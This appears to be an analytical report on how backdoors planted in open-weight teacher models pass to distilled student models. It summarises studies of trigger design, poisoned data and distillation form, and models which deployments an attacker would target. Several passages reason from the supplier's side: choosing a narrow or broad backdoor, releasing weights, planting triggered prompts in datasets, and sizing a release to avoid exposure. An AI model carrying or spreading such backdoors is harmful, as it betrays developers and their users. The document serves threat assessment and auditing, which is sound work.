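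Suppose a supplier must choose between the Alpaca-only design and the three-dataset design, and that as many developers train on ShareGPT as on code. Counting only the rates with the trigger, the Alpaca-only design would be better if more than about 85% of the developers that matter to the supplier trained on Alpaca. A supplier should therefore prefer a narrow backdoor if it is targeting one company whose data it knows, and a broad one, despite the lower rate in some students, if it would accept any victim.

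To see why the data matter, the researchers removed from Alpaca every example that shared anything with the trigger, then gradually put them back. Students inherited more of the backdoor when their training data overlapped more with the trigger. This suggests that a student trained on unusual or private material would be hard to attack, although none of the experiments used private data. The later version of the paper, which De Muri and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, still concludes that an attacker often needs only partial information about the dataset.

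Even a supplier who guesses the data correctly can't know how the developer will train the student. De Muri and colleagues repeated the Alpaca experiment with 28 variations in the student's training, and the rate with the trigger ranged from 11.0% to 78.9%. They call the attack robust because the backdoor survived in some form under nearly all of these variations, but the wide range leaves the supplier very unsure of its chances. The student at 78.9% had lost much of its general knowledge, so its developer would probably have discarded it. Another student reached 48.2% with hardly any such loss.

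These rates come from a worst-case study whose main results use the best-performing version of the backdoor for each dataset. A real supplier would have to choose a version before seeing any student, so its average result would probably be lower.

### Text passes on much less than probabilities

All of those students learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared students trained on the teacher's probabilities with students trained on its text, using the same 3,000 prompts, none of which contained the trigger. The teachers refused harmless requests at least 98.5% of the time when the trigger was present. The results below are for the trigger that transferred best.

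| Student | Teacher | Refusals with trigger, trained on text | Refusals with trigger, trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Same model | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | The 1.7-billion model | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma, 4 billion | Same model | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | The 4-billion model | 0.0% | 56.5% |

The students trained on probabilities refused only 4% to 6% of requests without the trigger, so most of them had a fairly clean backdoor. The students trained on text had no backdoor. Across all four triggers, and including students trained on number sequences, they refused 1.7% of triggered requests on average, compared with 2.2% for the original models, which had not been trained on a backdoored teacher's outputs.

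A backdoored teacher behaves normally when a prompt lacks the trigger, so its written answer contains nothing abnormal for the student to copy. However, the teacher may still assign the hidden behaviour a slightly higher probability than it should, even when it doesn't show that behaviour. A student trained to match all of the teacher's probabilities learns from these small deviations.

The experiment also supports the finding about predictable data. Mansurov and colleagues fitted one of their four triggers to the training text. In students trained on probabilities from that text, this trigger produced the rates in the table and was the most effective of the four in every student. The other three produced rates between 6.5% and 46.0%. The fitted trigger lost its advantage when the students trained on number sequences instead. It reached at most 9.0%, while one of the other triggers reached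 35.0% in the larger Gemma student. Most of these figures come from a single training run each, so small differences between them mean little, but the difference between 1.5% and 85.5% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

An evaluator who searches for an exact phrase could miss a backdoor that a student has inherited. Mansurov and colleagues at first counted an attack as successful only if the student repeated the teacher's refusal sentence word for word. Every student scored 0.0% by that measure, including the one that refused 85.5% of the time, because students refused in their own words.

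With enough examples, a student can inherit a backdoor from a teacher's text alone, without seeing the teacher's probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues used teachers that answered in French when a prompt contained a female name, and trained one student on the text of 4.5 million number sequences. The student first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples. The share of prompts with female names that it answered in French reached 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the last measurement. It never answered in French without such a name. The text-trained students of Mansurov and colleagues saw only 3,000 examples each, so their near-zero rates may not hold for a company that distils from millions of answers.

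The form of distillation can determine whether an attack is worth trying for a supplier. The coding agent in the earlier example was worth attacking if the chance of success was above 2.5%. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities would usually be well above that threshold. A student trained on a few thousand of the teacher's written answers would usually fall below it, because even a measured rate of 3% can come from ordinary refusals unrelated to the backdoor.

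The supplier has a reason to publish the teacher's weights despite the risk that scanners will find the backdoor. The teacher is harder to examine behind an interface that returns only text, but few small students will then inherit the backdoor.

### When the training data contain the trigger

Text transmits a backdoor much better if some of the student's training prompts include the trigger, because the teacher's responses then show the hidden behaviour and the student copies it. Sumit and colleagues tested this with teachers that refused ordinary requests containing a short meaningless string. Each student trained on 3,000 prompts, of which 150 (5%) contained the trigger in the main condition.

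The backdoor had two versions, which differed only in where the trigger appeared in the prompt. In one version, students in all three model families refused at least 95% of triggered requests. In the other, the rate was 79% for Gemma, 47% for Llama and 16% for Qwen, and the Qwen students refused slightly more often when the prompt contained some other odd string. Their teachers had refused 96% of the time. So the supplier might succeed with nearly every student or fail completely with one family, depending on the trigger's position, which barely affected the teacher.

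Surprisingly, some students learned the backdoor without a teacher. Students without a teacher trained on the same prompts with answers written by people, plus the fixed refusal on the 150 triggered prompts. With the version of the backdoor that transferred well, the Llama and Gemma students in this group refused between 87% and 93% of triggered requests and learned the backdoor almost as precisely as students of backdoored teachers did. A Qwen student without a teacher refused only about 10%, compared with 62% for one trained on the teacher's text and 95% for one that also matched the teacher's probabilities.

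An attacker who can place complete examples in a developer's dataset may therefore not need to supply a teacher at all. For the same reason, checking the teacher isn't enough to show that a student is safe. Sumit and colleagues recommend that auditors train a comparison student on the same data without the teacher, since otherwise they can't tell whether a backdoor came from the teacher or the dataset.

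The number of triggered prompts also mattered. The Qwen students learned almost nothing specific to the real trigger from 60 triggered prompts, but they did from 150, and increasing the number to 300 added little. Because the dataset always contained 3,000 prompts, the experiment can't show whether the number or the share of triggered prompts matters. If the number matters, a supplier would need to add only about 150 triggered prompts to a much larger dataset.

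When none of the prompts contained the trigger, Sumit and colleagues found no sign of inheritance in any family, even though these students also learned partly from probabilities. This seems to conflict with the results of Mansurov and colleagues, where some students inherited backdoors that nobody had fitted to the data, but the two teams counted differently. Sumit and colleagues counted only answers that began with the teacher's exact refusal, so they may have missed refusals in different words. The same kind of measure gave 0.0% for every student in Mansurov and colleagues' experiment.

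The researchers also found that a backdoor may work in fewer circumstances in the student than in the teacher. Gemma students refused at least 85% of requests when the trigger was in the same position as in their training prompts, and at most 14% when it was moved. Two of the three Gemma teachers still refused more than 80% of requests after the same move. An auditor who tests only one position could easily conclude that such a student has no backdoor.

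### A shared base model helps most when the data look innocent

Dubiński and colleagues trained their French-speaking student models only on number sequences, which have no visible connection with French or with women's names. The students showed the hidden behaviour on 23.5% of triggered prompts, compared with 95.5% for their teachers. They also showed it on 20.2% of prompts with names absent from the teachers' training data, and on 17.3% of prompts phrased in a new way.

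Someone reading the training data would find nothing wrong with it. The transfer of a backdoor from teacher to student seems to depend on both having the same base model, the model they were before anyone altered them. In this experiment, both began as the same Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. The usual explanation is that a change to one copy leaves traces in its output, and that training on this output passes the change only to another copy with nearly the same weights.

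To test whether the shared base was necessary, Dubiński and colleagues trained a larger Qwen model to count the letters in a list of words, then had it answer unrelated questions. A second copy of the model trained on these answers, and its counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A Nemotron model, from Nvidia, reached only 9.5% after training on answers from a Qwen model trained to count, compared with 9.3% for a Nemotron model trained on answers from an ordinary Qwen model. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%. The researchers did not repeat the test with the backdoor, so the claim that an unrelated student would not have inherited it is an inference from the counting results.

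Sharing a base model with the teacher matters much less when students train on ordinary text. De Muri and colleagues distilled a Llama 2 teacher that answered in French into a Mistral student, built by a different company. On Alpaca, the Mistral student picked up the backdoor slightly better than a Llama 2 student did (68.6% against 62.8%). This may be because ordinary instructions give any student enough examples related to the trigger, whereas numbers carry only traces that a near copy of the teacher can use.

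In the comparison by Mansurov and colleagues, students with the same base model as the teacher inherited more than the others in both families, but they were also larger. Either difference could explain the result, so a supplier can't tell from it whether to look for students that share its teacher's base model or for larger students.

A supplier who puts a backdoor in a popular open-weight model would have some reason to expect that some of its students will be closely related models. Developers who train a student to match the teacher's probabilities usually want one that splits text into the same tokens as the teacher, and the easiest way to get one is to choose a model from the same family. De Muri and colleagues chose their main pair of models partly because the two split text the same way.

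A supplier can probably conclude little from the experiment with numbers. The three main students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%, although the researchers prepared them in the same way. They also selected the number sequences in a way that favoured transfer, which a supplier could do only if it provided the data as well as the teacher. Dubiński and colleagues call their findings an existence proof and make no claim about how often such transfer would happen in commercial distillation.

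### The same student can be easy for one aim and hard for another

De Muri and colleagues tried two hidden behaviours, complying with harmful requests and answering in French, on the same three pairs of models. Alpaca was always both the anticipated and the actual training data. The table gives each conditional gap in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Complies with harmful requests: without / with trigger | Gap | Answers in French: without / with trigger | Gap |
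|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to smaller Qwen 2.5 | 45.3% / 63.3% | 18.0 | 1.7% / 49.7% | 48.0 |
| Llama 2 to Llama 2 | 5.1% / 25.3% | 20.2 | 1.9% / 62.8% | 60.9 |
| Llama 2 to Mistral | 21.1% / 20.7% | −0.4 | 3.3% / 68.6% | 65.3 |

The Qwen student has the highest success rate for harmful requests, but the Llama 2 student has the better backdoor, because it responds just as strongly to the trigger and still refuses nearly everything without it. The Mistral student has no working backdoor for harmful requests, though it has the best of the three for French.

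The strength of the backdoors in the teachers doesn't explain the contrast. The teachers complied with at least 96.3% of triggered harmful requests and answered between 82.9% and 89.8% of triggered prompts in French, yet harmful compliance was the weaker behaviour in the students. This is probably because distillation damages refusals even without an attacker, and that damage hides or replaces the backdoor in the Qwen and Mistral students. The French backdoor doesn't have this problem, since training on ordinary English instructions doesn't push a student towards French.

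*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) measured an untriggered preference instead of a backdoor. Across three students trained on the same poisoned data, the preference appeared in 6% to 96% of answers. The student that showed this preference most often showed a different one least often. How easily a student inherits a hidden behaviour therefore depends on both the student and the behaviour. An assessor who hears that a model family is "resistant" to inherited backdoors should ask which hidden behaviour the researchers tested.

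This complicates the supplier's choice of target. A backdoor that slants answers about a company may be closer to the French test, since a clean student wouldn't show the behaviour on its own. A backdoor that removes safety training may add less, because distillation damages that training even without a backdoor. Both comparisons are uncertain, because the French test is only a proxy for slanted answers. None of these teams measured whether students inherit a habit of writing insecure code, which is probably more useful to an attacker than a sudden change of language.

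How exact the output must be could also matter. The students that refused in their own words would still suit a supplier who wants a rival's product to turn customers away, but would be useless for an attack that depended on one precise command. Sumit and colleagues got students to repeat a fixed sentence, but only when the training data contained the trigger.

A behaviour that needs no trigger may pass through text more easily than a backdoor. Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers on questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and distilled them on unrelated material. Students that saw only the teachers' text improved their average score on the test from 26.3% to 31.1%, even though students in the same setting inherited no backdoor. The gain is small and comes from single runs, but it fits the idea that a change affecting all of a teacher's answers gives a student more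 to copy than one that appears only with a trigger. A supplier whose likely victims distil from text might therefore do better with a permanent slant, although everyone who tests the teacher would see it.

### From a success rate to a real deployment

A laboratory success rate is the share of triggered inputs that work, but the supplier needs to estimate the chance that a whole attack on one deployment succeeds. Suppose each triggered request to a student works 23.9% of the time, and the attacker can make ten requests. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 93% of the time, or 56% of the time if each request worked 7.8% of the time. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a student that refuses a request once will often refuse it again, but an attacker who can keep trying still needs a lower success rate per request than one who has a single chance.

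A difference in access can outweigh a large difference in how strongly two students inherit the backdoor. Anyone can query the hobby chatbot all day, so it could be easy to attack even if it inherited a weak backdoor. An attack on the bank's internal model would need a strong backdoor, because the supplier might reach that model through a single planted document.

All of the backdoor experiments used small models in laboratory settings, with teachers of at most 9 billion parameters and students of between half a billion and 9 billion. Each student learned from a single teacher, and researchers tested it without the filters, tools and operator's instructions that accompany a deployed model. Nobody has published comparable rates for students in commercial use. The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to those students than its size, so a figure like 23.9% is a poor estimate of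 how easily a particular company's student would inherit a backdoor.

The evidence for each condition also differs in quality:

| Condition | Effect on inheritance | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared base model | Seems necessary when the training data have no visible connection with the backdoor, but not when students train on ordinary text | Limited. Dubiński and colleagues tested a different base model only on letter counting, and the contrary case in De Muri and colleagues is a single pair of models |
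| Form of distillation | Probabilities transmit far more than text, unless there are millions of text examples or some contain the trigger | Fairly strong on direction. Mansurov and colleagues found it in all four students, mostly with single training runs |
| Predictable training data | A correct guess raises inheritance, and covering more datasets often lowers it on each one | Fairly strong on direction. De Muri and colleagues found it for two hidden behaviours, and Mansurov and colleagues found a similar effect for a third |
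| Attacker's aim | A change of language passes on more cleanly than compliance with harmful requests, and a student that resists one aim may be open to another | Moderate. De Muri and colleagues found it in three pairs of models, but researchers have tested few aims that would pay |

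## Who adopts an unknown teacher, and what its supplier can know about them

A student can inherit a backdoor only if its developer picks the backdoored teacher. In the invented example of three deployments, the assumed probability of this was 30% for the hobby chatbot, 5% for the coding agent and 1% for the bank's internal model. Even 1% is probably much too high for a supplier nobody has heard of.

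### Why developers use other people's teachers

Cost is an obvious reason to choose an open-weight teacher. Distillation takes a lot of teacher output, and *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, a Chinese news article by 龙 from mid-2026, gives output prices of $5 to $50 per million tokens for Anthropic's models. At those prices, 500 million tokens of teacher text would cost $2,500 to $25,000. A developer who downloads an open-weight teacher pays only for the computing power to run it. The article also cites UBS analysts who found that about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way.

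A developer also needs a licence that permits training on the teacher's output and selling the resulting student. Using Hugging Face data, 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* reports that over 80% of Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters carry fairly permissive licences, which allow modification and commercial use.

Other developers want to run the teacher on their own machines. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, says in the first of these articles that technology companies don't want to rely on a closed interface they can't control for a core capability. His company distributes open models, so he has an interest in that view. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, from the Open Source Initiative, which also advocates open models, lists control, lower costs and narrowing performance gaps as reasons for adoption. A hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to an outside company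 may have no option except a local model.

Benchmark rank has a large effect on which models people adopt. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and compared their use with their scores on two public leaderboards. Chinese models led American ones by much more in downloads than in performance. Lambert and Brand attribute this to people choosing the best open model by default, which can make a slightly better model far more popular. But some capable models had few downloads for their size. DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short of the downloads typical of large models, while large models from OpenAI and Nvidia had roughly 17 to 20 times the downloads typical for their size. A familiar name may explain part of that difference.

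Developers also differ in how much checking they can do. A developer who only suspects a teacher can't measure the conditional gap, because that requires knowing the trigger. She could train a second student from a teacher she trusts and compare the two, but this would roughly double her training costs. A routine safety test is cheaper, but it may give the wrong teacher the better score, as it would have in one of De Muri and colleagues' experiments. Most developers will therefore rely on reputation, and those who adopt an unknown teacher will tend to have little money, little time or a need that no familiar model meets.

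### A few model families dominate

Most published adaptations of language models start from a handful of open-weight families. The largest is Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 from Google's models. Qwen's total is 2.6 times Meta's, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year.

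Lambert and Brand report that Qwen accounted for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026, when Meta accounted for 11%. These percentages cover only derivatives of the models they tracked, and exclude copies converted for local use and anything with five downloads or fewer.

Other counts are much looser. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's figure. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas y lidera los modelos de pesos* notes that such totals can include compressed versions and mixtures of existing models, which involve no new teacher.

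Even the careful counts don't measure how many students each teacher has. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) calls a model derived if it starts from another model's weights. By that definition, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen is a derivative of Qwen, although its teacher was DeepSeek-R1. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the Hugging Face field where developers name a base model covers ordinary fine-tuning as well as distillation, so it can't be used to count a teacher's students either. The figures are better evidence about which models developers turn into students than about which models they use as teachers.

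Use through hosted services is closer to distillation from text than building derivatives is. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, DeepSeek had 31.1% of the traffic to leading open models in January 2026 and the Chinese company Xiaomi had 27.2%, according to Lambert and Brand. Qwen's lead in derivatives may therefore not extend to teachers, but a few developers still account for most of the use.

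This concentration makes $r$, the probability of adoption, very unequal between suppliers. An insider at a leading developer could reach a large share of all students with one change, while an unknown uploader competes for the rest. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes the adoption of new entrants in 2025, including the well-funded companies Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot, as quite limited. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a secondhand summary of the August report, says 85.6% of all models on the site have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Many of those downloads won't lead to a student.

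If each $r$ in the earlier example were a hundredth of its assumed value, the three deployments would add 5 to the value of the release instead of 500. Making the teacher and risking exposure would still cost 400, so the supplier would need 80 times as many such deployments to break even.

A supplier could get around this disadvantage by repackaging other organisations' models. Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-adapt versions of such models, is the third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's report, so an intermediary can evidently become popular without training a competitive model of its own. Nothing suggests that Unsloth's files are unsafe, but a developer who trusts a famous model should also find out who prepared the copy she downloaded.

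### How rare victims limit an attacker

Once some developers have adopted the teacher, the supplier still has to find the deployments worth exploiting. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley treats this as a classification problem. A target is viable if an attack on it would succeed and bring in more than the average cost of an attack. The attacker can't see viability directly and has to judge it from signs such as a person's address or occupation.

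Let $d$ be the share of targets that are viable, and suppose the attacker needs at least one success in every $1/T$ attempts. When viable targets are rare, the signs must satisfy

$$P(\text{signs} \mid \text{viable}) \;\ge\; \frac{T}{d} \times P(\text{signs} \mid \text{not viable})$$

In Herley's main example, one target in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts. Then

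$$\frac{T}{d} = \frac{1/20}{1/10{,}000} = 500$$

so the attacker needs signs that are 500 times as common among viable targets as among the rest. The formula is an approximation, and the exact figure is about 526.

A population of a million would contain 100 viable targets. If half of them showed the sign, no more than about 950 of the other 999,900 could show it. At that limit, the attacker would make about 1,000 attempts and succeed in 50.

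Few classifiers are that good. Herley cites mammograms, which detect about 94% of cancers and raise a false alarm in about 6.5% of healthy patients. A positive result is therefore about 14.5 times as common among patients with cancer as among healthy patients. The ratio for diagnosing appendicitis is about 7.8, even though doctors have had decades of practice and millions of cases to learn from.

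An attacker also needs past victims to learn what viable targets look like. If one target in 100,000 is viable, collecting enough examples is a huge job. This is even harder for a supplier of backdoored teachers, because there is no public record of exploited student models to learn from.

The threshold $T$ depends on what the attacker can afford. For the coding agent in the earlier example, the supplier could break even with one success in 40 attempts. It might still want better odds, because a run of failures can bankrupt an attacker whose method would be profitable in the long run. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley imagines an attack that costs $20 and works once in a thousand attempts. An attacker with $10,000 has roughly a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success, and can't tell whether the attack is unprofitable or they were just unlucky.

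Automation has the opposite effect. If attempts became so cheap that one success in 1,000 was enough, $T/d$ in the main example would fall from 500 to 10, which is between the ratios for appendicitis and mammograms. Herley also assumes that gathering the signs costs little compared with the attack. Language models can make that assumption more realistic because they read public documents cheaply, but they can't find a sign that nobody has published.

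### Missed victims and wasted attempts

A choosier attacker wastes fewer attempts but misses more viable targets. Herley's paper on the scams calculates the most profitable compromise for an attacker who, shown one viable and one non-viable target, picks the viable one 90% of the time. The calculation assumes that a success earns nine times what a failure costs.

| Share of targets that are viable | Viable targets attacked | Non-viable targets attacked | All targets attacked |
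|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81.8% | 18.2% | 24.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 34.0% | 1.3% | 1.63% |

When viable targets become ten times rarer, the number of victims falls by a factor of 24. The attacker is as skilled as before and each victim pays as much, but two thirds of the viable targets now escape because pursuing them would involve too many failed attacks.

A supplier's $d$ depends heavily on which deployments it chooses from. In the earlier example, the supplier successfully exploited four of a teacher's 200 students. Suppose those four were the only viable ones. If the supplier knew which 200 deployments used its teacher, one in 50 would be viable, and $T/d$ would be 2.5 for an attacker who needs one success in 20. If it had to pick the same four out of a million unrelated deployments, it would need signs about 12,500 times as common among those four as in the whole pool.

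Knowing who adopted the teacher is therefore more useful to the supplier than almost anything else it could learn. A supplier that runs the teacher as a paid service has a list of customers, although it may not know which of them are training students. A supplier that uploads the teacher as a file may see only a download count. Lambert and Brand point out that a company can download a model once, copy it to its own machines and run a large deployment from there, while automated tests can download the same small model repeatedly.

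### What outsiders can see of a student

Developers publish a fair amount about their models, mostly so that other people can use them or repeat the work.

| Kind of information | How often it is public | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Often, in a model card, code repository or paper | Ease |
| Teacher | Sometimes | Whether inheritance is possible at all |
| Training data | Sometimes, mainly in research papers | Ease |
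| Tools and permissions | Rarely | Payoff |
| Safeguards | Rarely | Ease and cost |
| Actual users and uses | Rarely | Payoff |

Public information, such as model cards (the descriptions developers publish with their models), is more useful for guessing whether a student inherited a backdoor than whether the backdoor is worth anything.

It also over-represents deployments with little worth stealing. *Supervised Fine Tuning of Large Language Models for Domain Specific Knowledge Graph* (2025) names all four of its starting models. One is a distilled model whose name gives both its teacher and its base. But the project extracts information about historical celebrities from the Chinese province of Hunan, so it would offer a thief very little. A bank that trains an internal model has no reason to publish a paper about it.

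The public record is incomplete even where developers mean to be open. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) traced models to their predecessors on Hugging Face and had to combine several kinds of metadata because no single kind was complete. A record of a model's ancestry also does not show whether anyone still runs the model.

Some attackers steal private information about their targets. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, quotes a report in CircleID's *The Importance of Understanding Attacker Target Selection* that the ransomware group DarkSide chose targets partly from corporate emails, and attacked one company in a week when it lacked clean backups. An attacker who already reads a company's email can learn far more about its models than any model card reveals, but may no longer need the backdoor.

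### Adoption sorts victims, but not by payoff

Attackers can sometimes get promising victims to identify themselves, as in the "Nigerian" fraud, where the scammer sends a mass email and has to work on everyone who replies. Herley asks why these emails still mention Nigeria, which many people associate with fraud. In one collection of them, 51% named Nigeria and another 34% named somewhere else in West Africa.

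He answers that the implausible story saves the scammer work. A scammer can waste hours on someone who replies to a believable email but later becomes suspicious. An absurd email puts such people off at the start, so those who reply are mainly people gullible enough to pay.

Suppose each reply costs 50 to pursue and each victim pays 2,000. If a believable email gets 1,000 replies and 20 victims, the scammer takes in 40,000 but spends 50,000, losing 10,000. If an absurd one gets 100 replies and 10 victims, the scammer makes 15,000 despite finding half as many victims. Herley's explanation fits the wording of the emails well, but he infers it from the economics and doesn't compare the earnings of real scammers.

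The victims of a backdoored teacher also select themselves, because only developers who chose it can be at risk from it. But they choose it because they need a model and trust this one, which has little to do with how much a thief could earn from them.

If there were 1,000 deployments of each kind in the earlier example, the original adoption rates would put the teacher in 300 hobby chatbots, 50 coding agents and 10 banks. Adoption helps by filtering out the other 2,640 deployments, which the supplier couldn't exploit anyway. But hobby chatbots, which aren't worth attacking, now make up five sixths of the remaining deployments, compared with a third of the original ones. Organisations with the most worth stealing usually have the resources to be more careful about their teachers, so the most valuable targets tend to be the least likely to adopt an unknown one.

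Developers' needs can have the opposite effect, making valuable targets more likely to adopt an unknown teacher. A company that handles valuable data may insist on a local model for that reason. A teacher that is good at one kind of work will also attract developers who do that work, so students of a coding teacher are more likely than most to have access to source code. No published data show which effect is stronger.

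The analogy also breaks down because a developer who downloads a teacher may never contact its supplier, whereas a victim of the email fraud writes back, so the scammer knows whom to pursue. Adoption makes the pool of victims smaller, with a higher proportion of viable targets, but doesn't reveal to the supplier who is in it.

### Attackers act on how promising a target looks

An attacker decides based on its own estimates of ease and payoff, which can be far from the real values. Suppose a successful attack on either of two coding agents would bring in 40,000, and each attempt costs 1,000.

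| Coding agent | Perceived ease | Profit the supplier expects | Real ease | Average profit in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks weak, is secure | 25% | 9,000 | 1% | −600 |
| Looks secure, is weak | 2% | −200 | 40% | 15,000 |

The supplier attacks the secure agent and loses money, and does not attack the weak one. An assessor who knew the real figures and assumed that attackers also knew them would have predicted an attack on the weak agent and not on the secure one.

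A supplier who judges students by how well the backdoor works in the teacher could be badly wrong, since a student may not inherit even a strong backdoor. The student's model card may also be out of date, naming a base model that the company has since replaced or omitting a filter that now protects the student.

Herley notes that everyone knows who the richest people in the world are, but attacking them is not a reliable way to make money because an attacker must be able to get the money out. Bellovin argues that defenders often protect the systems they consider valuable while attackers pursue others, such as the card-payment processors that most people in 2008 didn't know existed.

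Small errors in an attacker's estimates compound quickly. In one of Herley's calculations, an attacker thinks viable targets are ten times as common as they are, overestimates the gain relative to the cost by a factor of five, and believes it can tell viable targets from others 99% of the time when it can do so only 90% of the time. The attacker earns about 1/7,000 of what it expected.

Some weak targets escape even when an attacker judges them correctly. In Herley's model, attackers leave the least protected targets alone as long as there are too few of them to make the whole attack profitable. Other researchers have modelled attackers who always find and exploit the least protected target. If there are few others like it, a poorly protected student could run for years without trouble, and its operator might mistake that for evidence of good security.

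A supplier that can reach only a few students has few chances to learn from repeated attempts, and each failed attempt may expose the backdoor. Competing criminals have little reason to share their results, so each has to learn from its own failures.

### Does a widely released teacher need a search at all?

A supplier could avoid this problem by releasing a teacher widely and waiting for victims to adopt it. Bellovin describes the appeal of this approach in ordinary software, where attackers broke into the suppliers SolarWinds and Kaseya because one company gave them a way into thousands of others. If ordinary users trigger the backdoor, the supplier may not need to know who the victims are.

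A supplier who releases a teacher model widely doesn't need to look for people who might adopt it. But if the supplier has to exploit each deployment separately, they still have to search for targets among those who did adopt it.

Wide release also increases the risk of exposure. Suppose each student independently has a 0.1% chance of leading someone to discover and publicise the backdoor, and is worth 100 to the supplier if the backdoor stays secret.

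| Students | Chance that the backdoor stays secret | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 82% | 16,400 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 36,800 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 3,400 |

Under these assumptions, the supplier gains most when the teacher has about 1,000 students. The calculation probably understates the supplier's gain because it assumes that discovery wipes out all of it, whereas an attacker who steals passwords on the first day still has them after the backdoor is discovered. Students of one teacher also resemble each other, so a test that misses the backdoor in one may well miss it in the others.

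Public exposure also leaves the backdoor in existing students. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, found families with many generations of derivatives, including 146 for one IBM model. An operator whose student is several generations removed from the backdoored teacher may not know of the connection and could miss the warning. The supplier may also struggle to find that student, but anyone who reads about the backdoor, including other criminals, can now look for it too.

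## How attackers' choices change the frequency and success of attacks

An attacker who can tell even roughly which deployments are promising won't spread its attempts evenly across all deployments. An assessor who uses only averages can therefore misjudge the number of successful attacks by a large factor.

The argument assumes that deployments differ in how easy they are to attack and how much an attacker would gain. It also assumes that attackers notice some of these differences, though they misjudge many targets, and that they try more often where the prospects look better, because every attempt has some downside for them. If these assumptions hold, the deployments they attack aren't a random sample of all deployments. The selection effect is the resulting difference between attacked deployments and the rest.

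Experiments support the first premise well, at least for ease of attack, since some students inherit almost all of a backdoor and others none of it. The other two premises are assumptions about attackers, but they don't have to hold perfectly, because even attackers who often choose badly produce some selection effect if they do better than chance.

### Why averages give the wrong number of successes

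Let $a$ be a deployment's attack probability over a year and $s$ its ease (the $p$ in the supplier's calculation). The deployment then suffers a successful attack with probability $a \times s$. The average of this product over all deployments, $E[a \times s]$, usually differs from the product of the two averages. The gap between them is the covariance, which is positive when deployments that are easier than average also attract more attacks than average:

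$$\mathrm{Cov}(a,s) = E\big[(a - E[a])\,(s - E[s])\big]$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives $E[a \times s] - E[a] \times E[s]$, and therefore

$$E[a \times s] = E[a] \times E[s] + \mathrm{Cov}(a,s)$$

Take 100 deployments, with invented numbers. Ten are easy to attack and attackers can usually tell.

| | Deployments | Ease | Attack probability | Expected attacks | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
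| Easy | 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 3.00 |
| Hard | 90 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 0.09 |
| All | 100 | 0.105 on average | 0.068 on average | 6.8 | 3.09 |

The expected number of successes is 3.09, which is 4.3 times the 0.71 an assessor would get by multiplying the averages (6.8 × 0.105). The covariance of about 0.024 per deployment accounts for the difference of 2.4 successes over 100 deployments.

Dividing the equation by $E[a]$ gives the success rate per attack:

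$$\frac{E[a \times s]}{E[a]} = E[s] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,s)}{E[a]} = 0.105 + 0.349 = 0.454$$

So 45% of attacks succeed, although an attack on the average deployment would fail nearly nine times out of ten. The left-hand side is the average ease, weighting each deployment by how often attackers try it.

The 45% success rate of past attacks would mislead the operator of a hard deployment just as badly, because attacks on hard deployments succeed only 5% of the time, a ninth as often. A hard deployment has a 0.1% chance of being successfully attacked in a year, compared with 30% for an easy one, so the overall average of 3.09% is inaccurate for both.

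The effect still matters when attackers are worse at recognising easy targets. Suppose they make the same 6.8 attempts, but attack each easy target with probability 0.3 and each of the others with probability of about 0.042. They would then succeed about twice, or in 29% of attacks, which is almost three times the average ease.

### Why lower ease counts twice

Protecting a deployment makes each attack less likely to succeed. If attackers notice, it also persuades some of them not to try.

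Suppose a successful attack pays 100 and potential attackers' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Each deployment comes to the attention of one potential attacker, picked at random, who attacks if the expected payoff, $100 \times s$, is more than their cost. At an ease of $s = 0.6$, the 60% of potential attackers whose costs are below 60 would attack. The probability of an attack therefore equals $s$, and the probability of a successful attack is $s \times s = s^2$.

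| Ease | Attack probability | Probability of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60% | 36% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 9% |
| 0.15 | 15% | 2.25% |

Halving the ease of an attack halves both the number of attacks and the share that succeed, so a quarter as many succeed. An operator who looked only at the success rate would see it fall from 60% to 30% but miss that the number of attacks had also halved, because attacks that never happen leave no record.

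For small changes, the general rule is

$$\frac{\%\text{ change in successes}}{\%\text{ change in ease}} \approx 1 + \frac{s}{a}\,\frac{da}{ds}$$

The 1 is the direct effect of protection, and the other term is the attackers' response. In the example, the response term also equals 1, so successes vary with the square of the ease. Other assumptions about attackers would give this term other values.

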